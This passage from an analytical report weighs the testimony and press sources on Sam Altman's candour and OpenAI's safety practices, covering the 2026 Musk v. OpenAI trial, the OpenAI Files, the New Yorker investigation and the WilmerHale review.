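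The October 2025 restructuring left the nonprofit with the power to appoint and replace the subsidiary's directors, so the nonprofit did not formally lose control, as the twelve had feared it would.

### Sutskever's memo

The longest record of the complaints against Altman is a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote in the autumn of 2023. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he explained how he had compiled it.

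Sutskever believed that the board should dismiss Altman, and had been talking about him with the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. The first page of Sutskever's memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent the memo only to those three directors, in a disappearing email, because he worried about leaks. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

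Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. At the trial, Sutskever said he had talked with her "for a long time" about removing Altman, according to the radio station 97.9 WEVE. The two are not independent witnesses to anything in the memo that he learned from her.

Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Sutskever where each claim in the document had come from. He had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this after talking to Lightcap, and Sutskever had not checked it with Lightcap. He had also written that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Murati had told him that too, and he had not asked Brockman. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me", he said.

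Eddy then turned to the section on GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board. Sutskever had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose advice Altman had allegedly misreported. Sutskever did not know whether the joint board had reviewed the model, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had believed at the time that he knew Altman's position, but realised in hindsight that his knowledge was second-hand.

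He made this concession about his sources without retracting his view. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He still thought second-hand knowledge could be very useful, as "an invitation for further investigation".

Sutskever's memo named several people the directors might want to talk to, but hardly anyone seems to have done so. He did not know whether the directors had, and he recalled no discussion with them about it. He had not consulted the named people himself because, he said, "it didn't occur to me". He called the process that led to the firing "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

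A screenshot is better evidence than a rumour because anyone can read what Altman wrote, but someone chose which screenshots to include. Suppose that 1 in 500 messages from an honest chief executive looks deceptive out of context, compared with 1 in 50 from a dishonest one. Among 10,000 messages from each, the honest executive would have 20 that look deceptive and the dishonest one 200, so a colleague could fill a memo with 20 screenshots about either of them. The best way to tell the two apart would have been to ask the people involved what each message meant.

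Sutskever had also decided early that Altman should go. He testified that he had considered removing him for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The memo is valuable because he wrote it before anyone sued, but he wrote it to support a decision he had already made.

Some of Sutskever's evidence did not depend on Murati. He said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever knew first-hand what Altman had told him, though not necessarily what Altman had told Pachocki. Eddy asked whether Sutskever had perceived this as lying, but Sutskever's lawyer objected and Eddy moved on before he answered. Altman may have been dishonest, or may have been avoiding an argument between two people he wanted to keep.

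Sutskever testified in person on 11 May 2026. Fortune reported that he confirmed writing the memo and said he had later signed a letter calling for Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. He still believed what he had written. According to 97.9 WEVE, he told the jury that Altman's behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted safe AGI among such goals.

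His financial interest in OpenAI makes this criticism more believable, since he still owned shares that had risen in value since he left and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. However, he also runs a competing company. His concessions to Eddy helped OpenAI, where he had billions of dollars at stake, but there is little reason to doubt them because the memo itself attributed the Y Combinator story to Murati's conversation with Lightcap.

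Molo also asked Sutskever why he had left OpenAI. Sutskever replied that he had "a big new vision" that seemed to suit a new company better. Saunders had told the Senate that the leaders of the Superalignment team resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. That matches what Leike wrote about his own reasons, but Sutskever did not mention resources in his sworn answer. He could have had more than one reason, or preferred not to criticise a company he partly owned. Still, of the two leaders, only Leike's account directly supports Saunders's explanation.

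### Murati's two messages

The jury watched Murati's recorded deposition on 6 May 2026. She said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She testified that he was at times deceptive with her and others, undermined her, and set executives against one another. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that she said some problems continued after he returned, such as putting off controversial decisions and telling people what they wanted to hear.

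Murati also wanted Altman to stay. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the firing, feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and thought the board had not followed a trustworthy process. Although she had supplied much of the evidence against him, she could have wanted the board to restrain him without wanting it to dismiss him on a Friday afternoon with no explanation.

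Murati described her complaint as one about management, not primarily about safety. Headlines about a chief executive who lied about "safety standards" could give readers the opposite impression. Her best-documented example concerned the safety review for GPT-4 Turbo, but she described it as one case of his general habit of misreporting, which was not limited to safety.

A habit like that could still endanger safety. An executive who hears that the lawyers have approved something will normally stop asking about it, and the next executive might not check whether they did. So her testimony gives reason to worry about how reliable OpenAI's reviews were under Altman, but it doesn't support the claim that he set out to weaken them.

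Murati said Altman was "creating chaos" among the executives, Khaleej Times reported. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* mistakenly applies her remark to Musk, who had left the board in 2018.

### What the directors were not told

Toner said in her recorded testimony that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, after its release in November 2022. She was not surprised. "I was used to the board not being very informed about things", she said. This had led her to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee him.

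Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, supported her on the main point, testifying that the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" about a launch on that scale "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis would be a weak witness against OpenAI on her own, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Her answers on the stand also differed from those in her deposition, and Musk's opponents played recordings of it to the jury. When Zilis said that reviewing documents had reminded her of some messages, Eddy remarked that her "long-lost memories" had been recovered.

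But McCauley also testified that Altman had failed to inform the board before the launch. It is reasonable to accept this, because three directors agree on a simple fact about their own experience, and a single email announcing the launch beforehand would have proved them wrong.

The importance of the omission is easier to dispute. ChatGPT added a chat interface to technology much like what outside developers could already use, and OpenAI did not expect it to become famous. An executive might honestly have thought that the launch did not need the board's attention. Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause" for the firing and attributed it to a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Her complaint about the launch is stronger as part of that pattern.

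McCauley's deposition gives the most useful list of the incidents in that series. A lawyer put six to her, and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision.

| Incident | What McCauley could know first-hand | Who or what else supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman delayed adding an AI safety expert to the board | She took part in the search | Toner |
| He said the joint safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4 | What he told the directors | Toner, who found that only one had approval |
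| He did not tell the board about the India test | That he had not told her | Microsoft's admission that the test took place |
| He did not tell the board about ChatGPT before its release | That he had not told her | Toner and Zilis |
| He told another director that McCauley wanted Toner to leave | What she had really said | The director who heard him |
| He misreported legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo | Only that she had seen screenshots | Murati, who supplied them |

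Most of the wording came from the lawyer, who used terms such as "misrepresentation" and "failure to disclose", and McCauley usually answered yes. Her own words were milder. Asked about Altman's "foot-dragging" over the safety expert, she replied that the failure to add one had "exacerbated our concerns".

OpenAI has long maintained that Altman's firing was about trust, not safety, and the law firm it hired reached the same conclusion. McCauley's list makes that distinction look less clear. Three of the six incidents were failures of candour about safety reviews, and a fourth concerned who would sit on the board that asked about those reviews. Even directors with no opinion on whether GPT-4 was dangerous could have concluded that they would not find out if it was.

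Toner's deposition, as quoted by Heath, also covers three disputes about oversight that have little to do with safety. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo had a conflict of interest and should step down, because D'Angelo's company, Quora, offered a product that used AI models from several developers. The directors had already agreed that a conflict was unacceptable only if a director was involved with a company that trained its own competing models, and Quora did not. Brockman then gave a different reason. Altman agreed by phone to try talking to D'Angelo first, but Toner later learned that he had not really done so. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove a director who had become more active.

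The emails would show whether the reasons changed, but Toner inferred the motive. Brockman's reason was that D'Angelo was causing confusion inside OpenAI by being both a customer and a director, and that reason might have been sincere.

The board also learned by accident that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up fund. D'Angelo heard questions about the fund at a dinner and emailed his colleagues, and the ownership came out in the replies. Toner, who qualified her account of the ownership with "as I understand it", objected because Altman sat on the board as a supposedly independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI. Owning the fund in name would not necessarily mean profiting from it, and the fund's legal papers would show how much Altman stood to gain.

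The third dispute concerned Will Hurd, a former congressman who had left the board to run for president. Toner testified that Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's campaign and still expected him to return as a director. She took the plan as a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence". But she, McCauley and D'Angelo learned of it in time to object, and Altman dropped it.

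McCauley made the broadest accusation, describing a "culture of lying and culture of deceit" that had spread from Altman to other leaders, as quoted by Sarkari Forms. She was poorly placed to see this herself. Sutskever testified that she came to the office about as often as the board met, and The Mendocino Voice reported her saying that the board had been "hearing about" the toxic culture. On this subject she was mostly passing on what executives, including Sutskever and Murati, had told her.

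Toner said less about the quality of the safety work. She compared building AI models to alchemy, because nobody has a clear-cut way to test them for safety, and said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Her description of the methods is unflattering, but it describes an improvement during the period she could observe.

OpenAI's lawyers responded in part by using Sutskever's testimony to question Toner's loyalties. He recalled that in October 2023 she had published an article praising Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, and thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He also testified that in the days after the firing the board considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that Toner was the most supportive, though he did not know which side had proposed the merger. If his memory is right, Toner may have trusted Anthropic's leaders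 more than Altman, which could have made her quicker to see deceit in an ambiguous email. That would not explain why Zilis, who had no such sympathies, also complained about ChatGPT.

### Campbell on the stand

Campbell testified in person on 7 May 2026. Unlike the directors, she had worked at OpenAI every day. She said that when she joined in 2021, the company was "very research-focused" and people often talked about AGI and safety, but over time it became "more like a product-focused organization". She told the jury that when her AGI Readiness team was closed, staff could apply for other jobs inside the company, but about half left instead. She said the mission would be hard to achieve without that kind of work. She had also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of the people they replaced.

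The shift towards products is hardly in doubt, because OpenAI had no mass-market chatbot in 2021 and had hundreds of millions of users by the time of the trial. The two sides disputed whether safety suffered as a result. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the shift funded the mission. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell accepted that building AGI probably needed a lot of money. The Mendocino Voice reported a more guarded answer, that OpenAI needed computing power for commercial products but did "not necessarily" need it for the mission. She may well have given both answers, since OpenAI promised to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and a person can believe that building AGI is expensive without believing that OpenAI has to build it.

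The lawyers also pointed out that in November 2023 Campbell, along with almost all of her colleagues, had signed the letter demanding Altman's reinstatement. She explained that she had seen his return as the best way to keep OpenAI from collapsing. She had feared that its staff would otherwise move to Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

The letter threatened the move to Microsoft that Campbell said she wanted to avoid, but people often make threats they hope not to carry out. Her explanation matches what Sutskever and Murati said about their own support for Altman's return. All three thought the company was about to collapse, and none of them said they had come to trust him. The signatures are therefore poor evidence of what employees thought of his honesty. A message Campbell sent at the time would be better evidence for her explanation than her memory in 2026.

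Other employees may have had financial reasons. The firing coincided with a tender offer, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, so a collapse could have cost them money. Molo asked Sutskever whether he had worried about his own equity that weekend, and Sutskever said he had not.

OpenAI's lawyers also got Campbell to say that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than xAI's. She rightly called this her "speculative opinion", since she had never worked at xAI. The answer was effective against Musk, who had agreed under questioning that xAI carries the safety risk he associates with for-profit AI companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. It has little bearing on whether OpenAI kept its promises, because a company can be safer than a careless competitor and still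 fall short of its own rules. If anything, Campbell is a more credible critic of OpenAI because she was willing to give an answer that hurt the side that had called her.

### Joshua Achiam and the defence

Some of OpenAI's witnesses had interests of their own, including Joshua Achiam, a longtime safety researcher at the company. Altman had put him in charge of mission alignment in 2024. That group took over some of the AGI Readiness team's projects, so Achiam was in a better position than Campbell to know what happened to the work after she left. But he also had a stake in OpenAI worth more than $10 million, which could have lost much of its value if Musk won.

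A witness with a stake like that calls for the same caution as a critic who works for a competitor, but money does not reliably predict which side a witness will help. Sutskever's stake was worth roughly $4 billion, and he still told the jury that Altman's conduct had been bad for the mission.

### What cross-examination changed

OpenAI's lawyers did more damage to the sources of the accusations than to the accusations themselves.

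| Claim | Main witness | Result of the questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported legal advice about a safety review | Murati | Survived, because she had checked with the lawyer |
| Nobody told the directors about ChatGPT in advance | Toner | Survived, with two other directors agreeing |
| Altman lied consistently to his executives | Sutskever | Narrowed to what he and Murati each saw themselves |
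| Y Combinator removed Altman for similar behaviour | Sutskever | Fell as evidence, because he had it third-hand and unchecked |
| OpenAI moved from research to products | Campbell | Survived as a description, but OpenAI offered a defensible reason |
| The board was right to fire Altman when it did | Toner and McCauley | Weakened, since Sutskever and Murati both faulted the process |

Sutskever's testimony gives an outsider no reason to believe the Y Combinator story beyond Murati's report of what Lightcap said. The story may still be true, but Murati or Lightcap would be a better source for it.

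Altman also faced hostile questions, and Molo spent much of the cross-examination on whether people could trust him. Altman's lawyers then complained to the court about "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", Tech Brew reported. The complaint was fair about the questions themselves, because asking a witness whether a former colleague called him a liar produces no new evidence that he lied. Evidence could come from the witness's answer or from a document the lawyer was holding.

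### A verdict about dates

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The American Bazaar reported that she had been ready to dismiss the case immediately.

Fortune (2026) noted that the jury did not rule on the merits. Musk had three years to bring his claims, and OpenAI argued that any harm he complained of took place before 2021. The verdict form covered only these time limits, according to The Decoder (2026).

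The verdict depended on what Musk knew by 2021, and the safety incidents that Murati, Toner and Campbell described all happened in 2022 or later, so a juror could have given the same answer whether or not they believed the testimony. The verdict is therefore almost no evidence for or against any claim about safety or candour in this case (a likelihood ratio of about 1). OpenAI cannot fairly cite it as proof that its former insiders were wrong, but it also contains no finding in their favour.

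Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would take it to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Molo told the judge the same thing in court, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. It is unclear whether Musk has since filed the appeal. If he has, the appeals judges would mainly have to decide whether the ruling on the time limit was sound. They could do that without deciding whether Altman had misled his board, a question that would go to a jury only in a new trial.

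## The OpenAI Files and press investigations

Most people will read the former insiders' claims in articles that quote earlier articles, not in the depositions from Musk's lawsuit, so one person's account can look like several. The best-known compilation is The OpenAI Files, a website that two American nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, launched on 18 June 2025. Farrow and Marantz's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, relied much more on new interviews and private papers than The OpenAI Files did.

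### Who made the Files

Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, spent about a year collecting public information about OpenAI and a month working on the OpenAI Files, according to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works* (2025). The site runs to more than 50 pages and 10,000 words and covers four areas of concern: the company's planned restructuring, transparency and safety, conflicts of interest, and Altman's integrity.

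Johnston and his colleagues drew on company disclosures, legal complaints, open letters, social media posts and press reports. The publishers' press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (The Tech Oversight Project, 2025), puts the number of sources at over 200, including testimony from "dozens of ex-employees". Nolan noted that news outlets had already reported much of the information.

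The two groups stated that they had received no funding, editorial direction or other support from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI. They did not name their donors in that statement. But some of the site's harshest quotations came from people who by then worked at competing companies, including Leike, Sutskever and Murati.

The groups demanded that OpenAI keep its limits on investors' profits, put its mission first and accept stronger oversight. OpenAI dropped the profit limits when it restructured four months later, but it went somewhat further toward meeting the demand for oversight. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, concluded in September 2026 that decisions about safety and security were the one narrow area where the nonprofit had kept total control.

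OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge and did not respond to Nolan. Its silence means little, because it had already answered many of the original stories. The June 2025 text predates the unsealed depositions and the trial, so it does not include Sutskever's later admission of how much of his information was second-hand.

### Where the safety claims came from

Filonov, in a summary also called *The OpenAI Files*, listed three main findings from the part on transparency and safety: OpenAI had used its exit contracts to silence staff, rushed safety tests to meet launch dates, and had what insiders called a culture of recklessness and secrecy. The site also covers the 2023 break-in and the computing power promised to the Superalignment team. The accusation of rushed testing combines two stories, and counting them separately gives six claims to trace.

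| Claim | First report | Original source | Support from the company or documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit contracts threatened vested equity | Vox, May 2024 | Leaked contracts | Executives' signatures and an apology |
| The Superalignment team did not get its promised computing power | Fortune, May 2024 | Six anonymous people, after Leike's posts | The promise itself |
| OpenAI had a culture of "recklessness and secrecy" | New York Times, June 2024 | Nine current and former employees | None |
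| OpenAI kept the 2023 break-in private | New York Times, July 2024 | Two anonymous people | None published |
| Testers had one week for GPT-4o | Washington Post, July 2024 | Three anonymous insiders | Confirmation from a representative of the testing team |
| Testers had only days for new models in 2025 | Financial Times, April 2025 | Unnamed testers | None |

The phrase "recklessness and secrecy" comes from a New York Times article. In the text reproduced by OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*, it is the reporter's description of what the group had alleged, not a quotation from a particular person. Filonov wrote that insiders had described this culture "to analysts", as if the makers of the Files had interviewed them, but the makers were repeating the newspaper article, which was a year old.

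According to TechBriefly (2025), the Financial Times's sources had spent six months testing GPT-4 and discovered worrying capabilities only after two months. If that is right, a one-week test might have missed them. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

### How many sources remain

Suppose that each group of people who told one newspaper the same story counts as a single source. The six claims then have at most seven:

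1. the exit contracts
2. Fortune's six informants
3. the employees behind the right-to-warn letter
4. the two people who described the break-in
5. the Washington Post's three insiders
6. the testing team's representative
7. the testers of 2025

Even seven independent sources may be too many, because Fortune's informants, the letter's signatories, the people who described the break-in and the Post's insiders all spoke between May and July 2024, and some may be the same people. Saunders, for example, had worked on Superalignment and signed the letter. If all four groups belonged to one circle of colleagues, they would count as one source, and the total would fall to four. These claims therefore have between four and seven independent sources. That range does not apply to the whole site, whose 200 sources also cover Altman's investments and the company's structure.

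Later articles make the evidence look larger without adding any witnesses. The Sun Journal reprinted the Post's story about GPT-4o, and Futurism retold it. In 2025, Windows Central repeated the old complaint about the launch party alongside the new ones about testing times. It also misquoted "prior to knowing" as "before knowing", which keeps the meaning but could make one remark look like two.

Aschenbrenner could be counted twice in the same way. *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (Hollingworth, 2024) begins with an unnamed employee who warned about national security after the break-in, while the extract in Slashdot's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets* names Aschenbrenner as the person who objected. Signatories can also be counted twice. Twelve former OpenAI employees offered the court a brief in 2025, and seven former OpenAI employees signed the right-to-warn letter. Four people signed both by name,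 so the total is at most 15 people, not 19.

### The computing-power claim, step by step

| Date | Who made or repeated the claim | Where the information came from | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Its own announcement | The promise of 20 percent |
| 17 May 2024 | Leike | His own experience | His team had been short of computing power |
| 21 May 2024 | Fortune | Six anonymous people | Leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips |
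| September 2024 | Saunders | His time on the team and later knowledge | No figure |
| June 2025 | The OpenAI Files | Published reports | Nothing |
| April 2026 | Farrow and Marantz | Four people on or close to the team, and Leike | A share of 1 to 2 percent, and Murati's reply to Leike |
| April 2026 | Tech Brew and Zvi | The New Yorker | Nothing |

Leike, Saunders, Fortune's (2024) six informants and The New Yorker's four could be twelve people or as few as six, because Leike, Saunders and The New Yorker's four could all have been among Fortune's six. Their agreement is good evidence that the team received much less than 20 percent, because people who need computing power every day would notice how much they had. It is weaker evidence for the exact share, which may come from a single internal estimate.

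Repetition matters most for the 1 to 2 percent figure. Suppose the New Yorker article alone has a likelihood ratio of 4 for that figure, enough to raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that it is correct from 30 to 63 percent. Someone who counted Tech Brew and Zvi as two more independent sources would use a ratio of 64 (4 × 4 × 4) and wrongly arrive at 96 percent.

The most valuable addition from 2026 is a conversation in which Leike complained to Murati and she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic, according to the passage Zvi quoted in *OpenAI #16*. If she did say this, it fits poorly with OpenAI's later explanation that the promise covered safety work across the whole company. An executive who understood it that way would more naturally have told him that other teams were using the rest. The passage does not make clear whether the reporters heard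 this from Leike or Murati. OpenAI disputed the researchers' belief that it was keeping its better chips for profitable work, but the passage includes no denial of the 1 to 2 percent figure.

### What a compilation can add

Johnston described the Files to The Verge as "an archival project". Collecting old articles can be useful because two together can support a conclusion that neither supports alone. In July 2024, the testing team's representative told The Washington Post that the team was rethinking its approach after the rushed tests of GPT-4o. Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time. Someone who reads only the second story might not think to ask what came of that rethinking.

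Comparing promises with later conduct works especially well when both are in writing, because readers can see the change without relying on a former insider's honesty. OpenAI once capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so that most of the wealth from very powerful AI would go to humanity, and later announced that it would remove the cap. Filonov's summary likewise compares Altman's statement that he had not known about the threat to employees' equity with the documents Altman had signed.

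A compilation contains no new observations. If the Post's informants misremembered the GPT-4o schedule, quoting them again would not correct the mistake, and each retelling can introduce another. For example, TechCrunch's report, which appears in NASCUS's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ Push for Oversight in the Race to AGI*, connects the phrase "deceptive and chaotic behavior" with the attempt to remove Altman in 2023. In the Files, the complaint came from senior staff at his first start-up, years before OpenAI existed.

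Filonov's summary has a similar problem. It gives Altman's false statement about legal approval as an example of lying to board members, but Murati, who was not a director, testified that he had made the statement to her. In both cases the retelling made the charge look closer to the board's reasons for firing Altman. Anyone using an item from the Files should therefore trace it to the original article, post or document.

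### Was the site assembled to make a case?

The groups behind the OpenAI Files did not hide their aims. The Midas Project describes part of its work as countering "corporate propaganda". Johnston told The Verge that he wanted readers to draw their own conclusions, but the press release announcing the site already contained some. In it, Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, accused Altman of repeated lying and self-dealing and said he had "refused to invest in product safety".

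That last accusation is false as worded. The OpenAI representative told the Post that the company had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on human evaluators for GPT-4o alone. A critic could make the different charge that OpenAI spent too little or gave the evaluators too little time.

The site's makers called it a collection of "documented concerns", which leaves no obvious place for favourable evidence. None of the three safety findings Filonov listed favours the company. Yet by June 2025 there was evidence in its favour. Toner had told the Senate that Altman's account of OpenAI's pre-release testing was fair. The representative had described an older, tested version of GPT-4o that the company could have launched instead. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI cited tests of its o1 model by two outside organisations, Apollo Research and METR. This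 is OpenAI's own account, but Apollo and METR could have contradicted it.

The missing evidence weakens the site's claim of a "pattern" more than it weakens the individual items. Two watchdogs searching ten years of a famous company's history for faults will find many, whether or not the company is unusually careless. But individual items, such as the exit contracts, are just as damaging whether or not the people who collected them are hostile to OpenAI.

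### What The New Yorker added

Farrow and Marantz worked on their article for about a year and a half. Farrow said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that they had interviewed well over 100 people. The reporters also spoke to Altman more than a dozen times and read documents that had never been published in full.

Those papers included Sutskever's memos. Farrow and Marantz described about 70 pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, some photographed with a phone, apparently to avoid detection on company devices. The memo about Altman, which they saw in the original, opens with a list headed "Sam exhibits a consistent pattern of", and "Lying" is the first item. The shortened phrase "a consistent pattern of lying" omits the other complaints on the list.

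The article also reports that executives in OpenAI's early years discussed a plan to make governments compete to fund the company's technology. Hedley, a policy adviser, recalled someone asking what would happen "if we sold it to Putin". Greg Brockman denied that he had been serious, and the executives dropped the plan after employees talked about quitting. Farrow and Marantz had accounts from several people and documents from the time. One of those people was Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director. He later co-founded Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, but his interest matters less because the documents also support the account.

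Not all of the article's witnesses were new.

| Person | The OpenAI Files (2025) | The New Yorker (2026) | Musk's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murati | Quotation from The Atlantic | Interview | Deposition |
| Sutskever | Quotation from The Atlantic | Memos | Deposition and live testimony |
| Leike | Posts on X | Interview | None |
| Dario Amodei | Quotation from a book | Notes | None |

The journalist Karen Hao wrote both the Atlantic article and the book *Empire of AI*, so any mistake in her reporting could affect the quotations from Murati, Sutskever and Amodei. The New Yorker article provides a partial check on one of these quotations. Hao quoted Sutskever as doubting that Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI", and Farrow and Marantz reported in the New Yorker that he had said almost the same words to another board member. Hao and the New Yorker reporters may have spoken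 to different people who remembered the remark, or to the same person.

Murati stood by her account, telling Farrow and Marantz, "Everything I shared was accurate." Her statement is not independent evidence of what Altman told her, because it comes from the same witness.

### Amodei's notes

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until he left in 2020 and helped found Anthropic, which he now runs. His notes cover events from before most of the main witnesses joined OpenAI or its board. In 2019, while the company was negotiating an investment from Microsoft, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top item was the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with another responsible developer that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

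According to the article as quoted by Zvi, Altman agreed to protect the clause. As the deal was closing, Amodei discovered that it included a provision letting Microsoft block mergers. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and made another colleague confirm it. Altman told the reporters that he did not remember this.

Amodei has a strong commercial reason to make OpenAI's chief executive look dishonest. The best way to limit the effect of that bias is to check each part of the story separately. The text of the Microsoft agreement could show whether the provision existed, and the colleague could confirm the confrontation. Altman's motive is harder to establish, because he might have forgotten a clause in a long contract or misunderstood its effect.

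The evidence for a second story in the notes is weaker. Altman allegedly told Amodei and his sister Daniela that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup. Daniela Amodei brought in the executive, who denied making the accusation, and Altman then denied having said so. The most striking dialogue came from a person "briefed on the exchange", who may not have been in the room. Altman remembered accusing the Amodeis only of "political behavior".

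Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) noted that Amodei and Sutskever had both left to found AI companies. But neither man had simply copied the other's complaints. Amodei's notes cover an earlier period, and Sutskever's memo drew heavily on material that Murati supplied in 2023. Farrow and Marantz also reported that the two men had never been close friends. Complaints about different events several years apart support each other better than two accounts of the same week, although Sutskever may have heard some of Amodei's complaints while they were colleagues.

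The reporters said neither man's papers contained a "smoking gun". The papers described many smaller incidents that a reader might dismiss one at a time, such as Altman offering the same job to two people. They are therefore better evidence about Altman's candour than about whether OpenAI's models were safe.

### Altman's answers

After Altman was fired, the directors pressed him on a call to admit a pattern of deception. People on the call heard him say, "I can't change my personality." He told Farrow and Marantz that he did not recall the exchange and might have meant that he tried to be "a unifying force". He attributed the criticism to having been "too much of a conflict avoider", especially early in his career. A board member took the remark to mean that Altman would keep lying. Under both explanations, he told people what they wanted to hear, but they differ on whether he meant to deceive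 them.

He was more direct about safety. Tech Brew quoted him telling the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff". He added that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The first remark is some of the best evidence that he and the departed safety researchers had different priorities, because it came from him, but it does not show that he skipped a particular test. AI Directory reported that he also answered the article in a blog post.

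### What fact-checking contributes

Farrow said he spent many hours on the phone with Altman while finishing the article, and left out some material, even where it might be true, because Altman persuaded him it could be sensationalist. Someone compiling a dossier can also leave out a weak story, but cannot question its anonymous source and usually does not know what the original reporter saw.

Access to documents can also uncover a conflict between two records. When OpenAI created its capped-profit company, Holden Karnofsky, a director, objected that the deal undervalued the nonprofit. Notes from the time record him voting against it. OpenAI gave the reporters minutes that record him abstaining, and said several employees remembered the same. Karnofsky is Amodei's brother-in-law, so he was not a neutral observer. But the notes and the minutes cannot both be right, and someone with only the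 minutes would have had no reason to doubt them.

Fact-checking has limits. An answer such as "Altman does not recall" is almost no evidence either way, since someone might forget a conversation or pretend to have forgotten it. Readers also cannot inspect the memos or learn how many people confirmed an anonymous account. Zvi, who distrusts Altman, found the article mostly fair but thought some of its framing was designed to make events look suspicious.

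The number of interviews is also a poor guide to the number of observations. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said most of the sources had found they could not rely on what Altman told them. Many of them knew one another, and Farrow told The Verge that people who had been nervous about speaking were talking openly by the end. Some may have been waiting until it was safe to tell the truth, while others may have reinterpreted an ordinary misunderstanding after hearing that many colleagues considered Altman a liar. Notes or emails written before 2023 would help distinguish the two groups.

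## The company's inquiry, the staff who disagree, and the witnesses' motives

OpenAI's best answer to its former insiders is an inquiry by lawyers who had read the company's own records. After Altman returned, the new board formed a special committee of two directors, board chairman Bret Taylor and former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers. According to OpenAI (2023), they interviewed several leading law firms and hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review the events around Altman's firing.

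### The WilmerHale review

The committee published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm had conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives, and read more than 30,000 documents. It traced the firing to a loss of trust between Altman and the old board. OpenAI reported that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", nor from concerns about the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

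WilmerHale also criticised the old board for dismissing Altman quickly, without warning the people most affected, conducting a full inquiry or letting him answer their concerns. Sutskever later testified that the process was rushed. The firm concluded that the directors had the power to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Taylor announced that the board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. The board then had only three members, including Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman less than four months earlier. D'Angelo knew the old board's evidence and had no obvious reason to do Altman a favour, since Altman had once tried to remove him as a director. His support is some of the best evidence on Altman's side. But D'Angelo had also seen nearly the whole staff threaten to leave, and he could have backed Altman in March without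 thinking that the November complaints were false.

Toner's own words support the finding about safety. Fortune (2023) reported that, after leaving the board, she wrote on X that the decision to fire Altman had been about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work. So it is almost certainly false that they fired him because they had discovered a dangerous model.

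### What the inquiry left open

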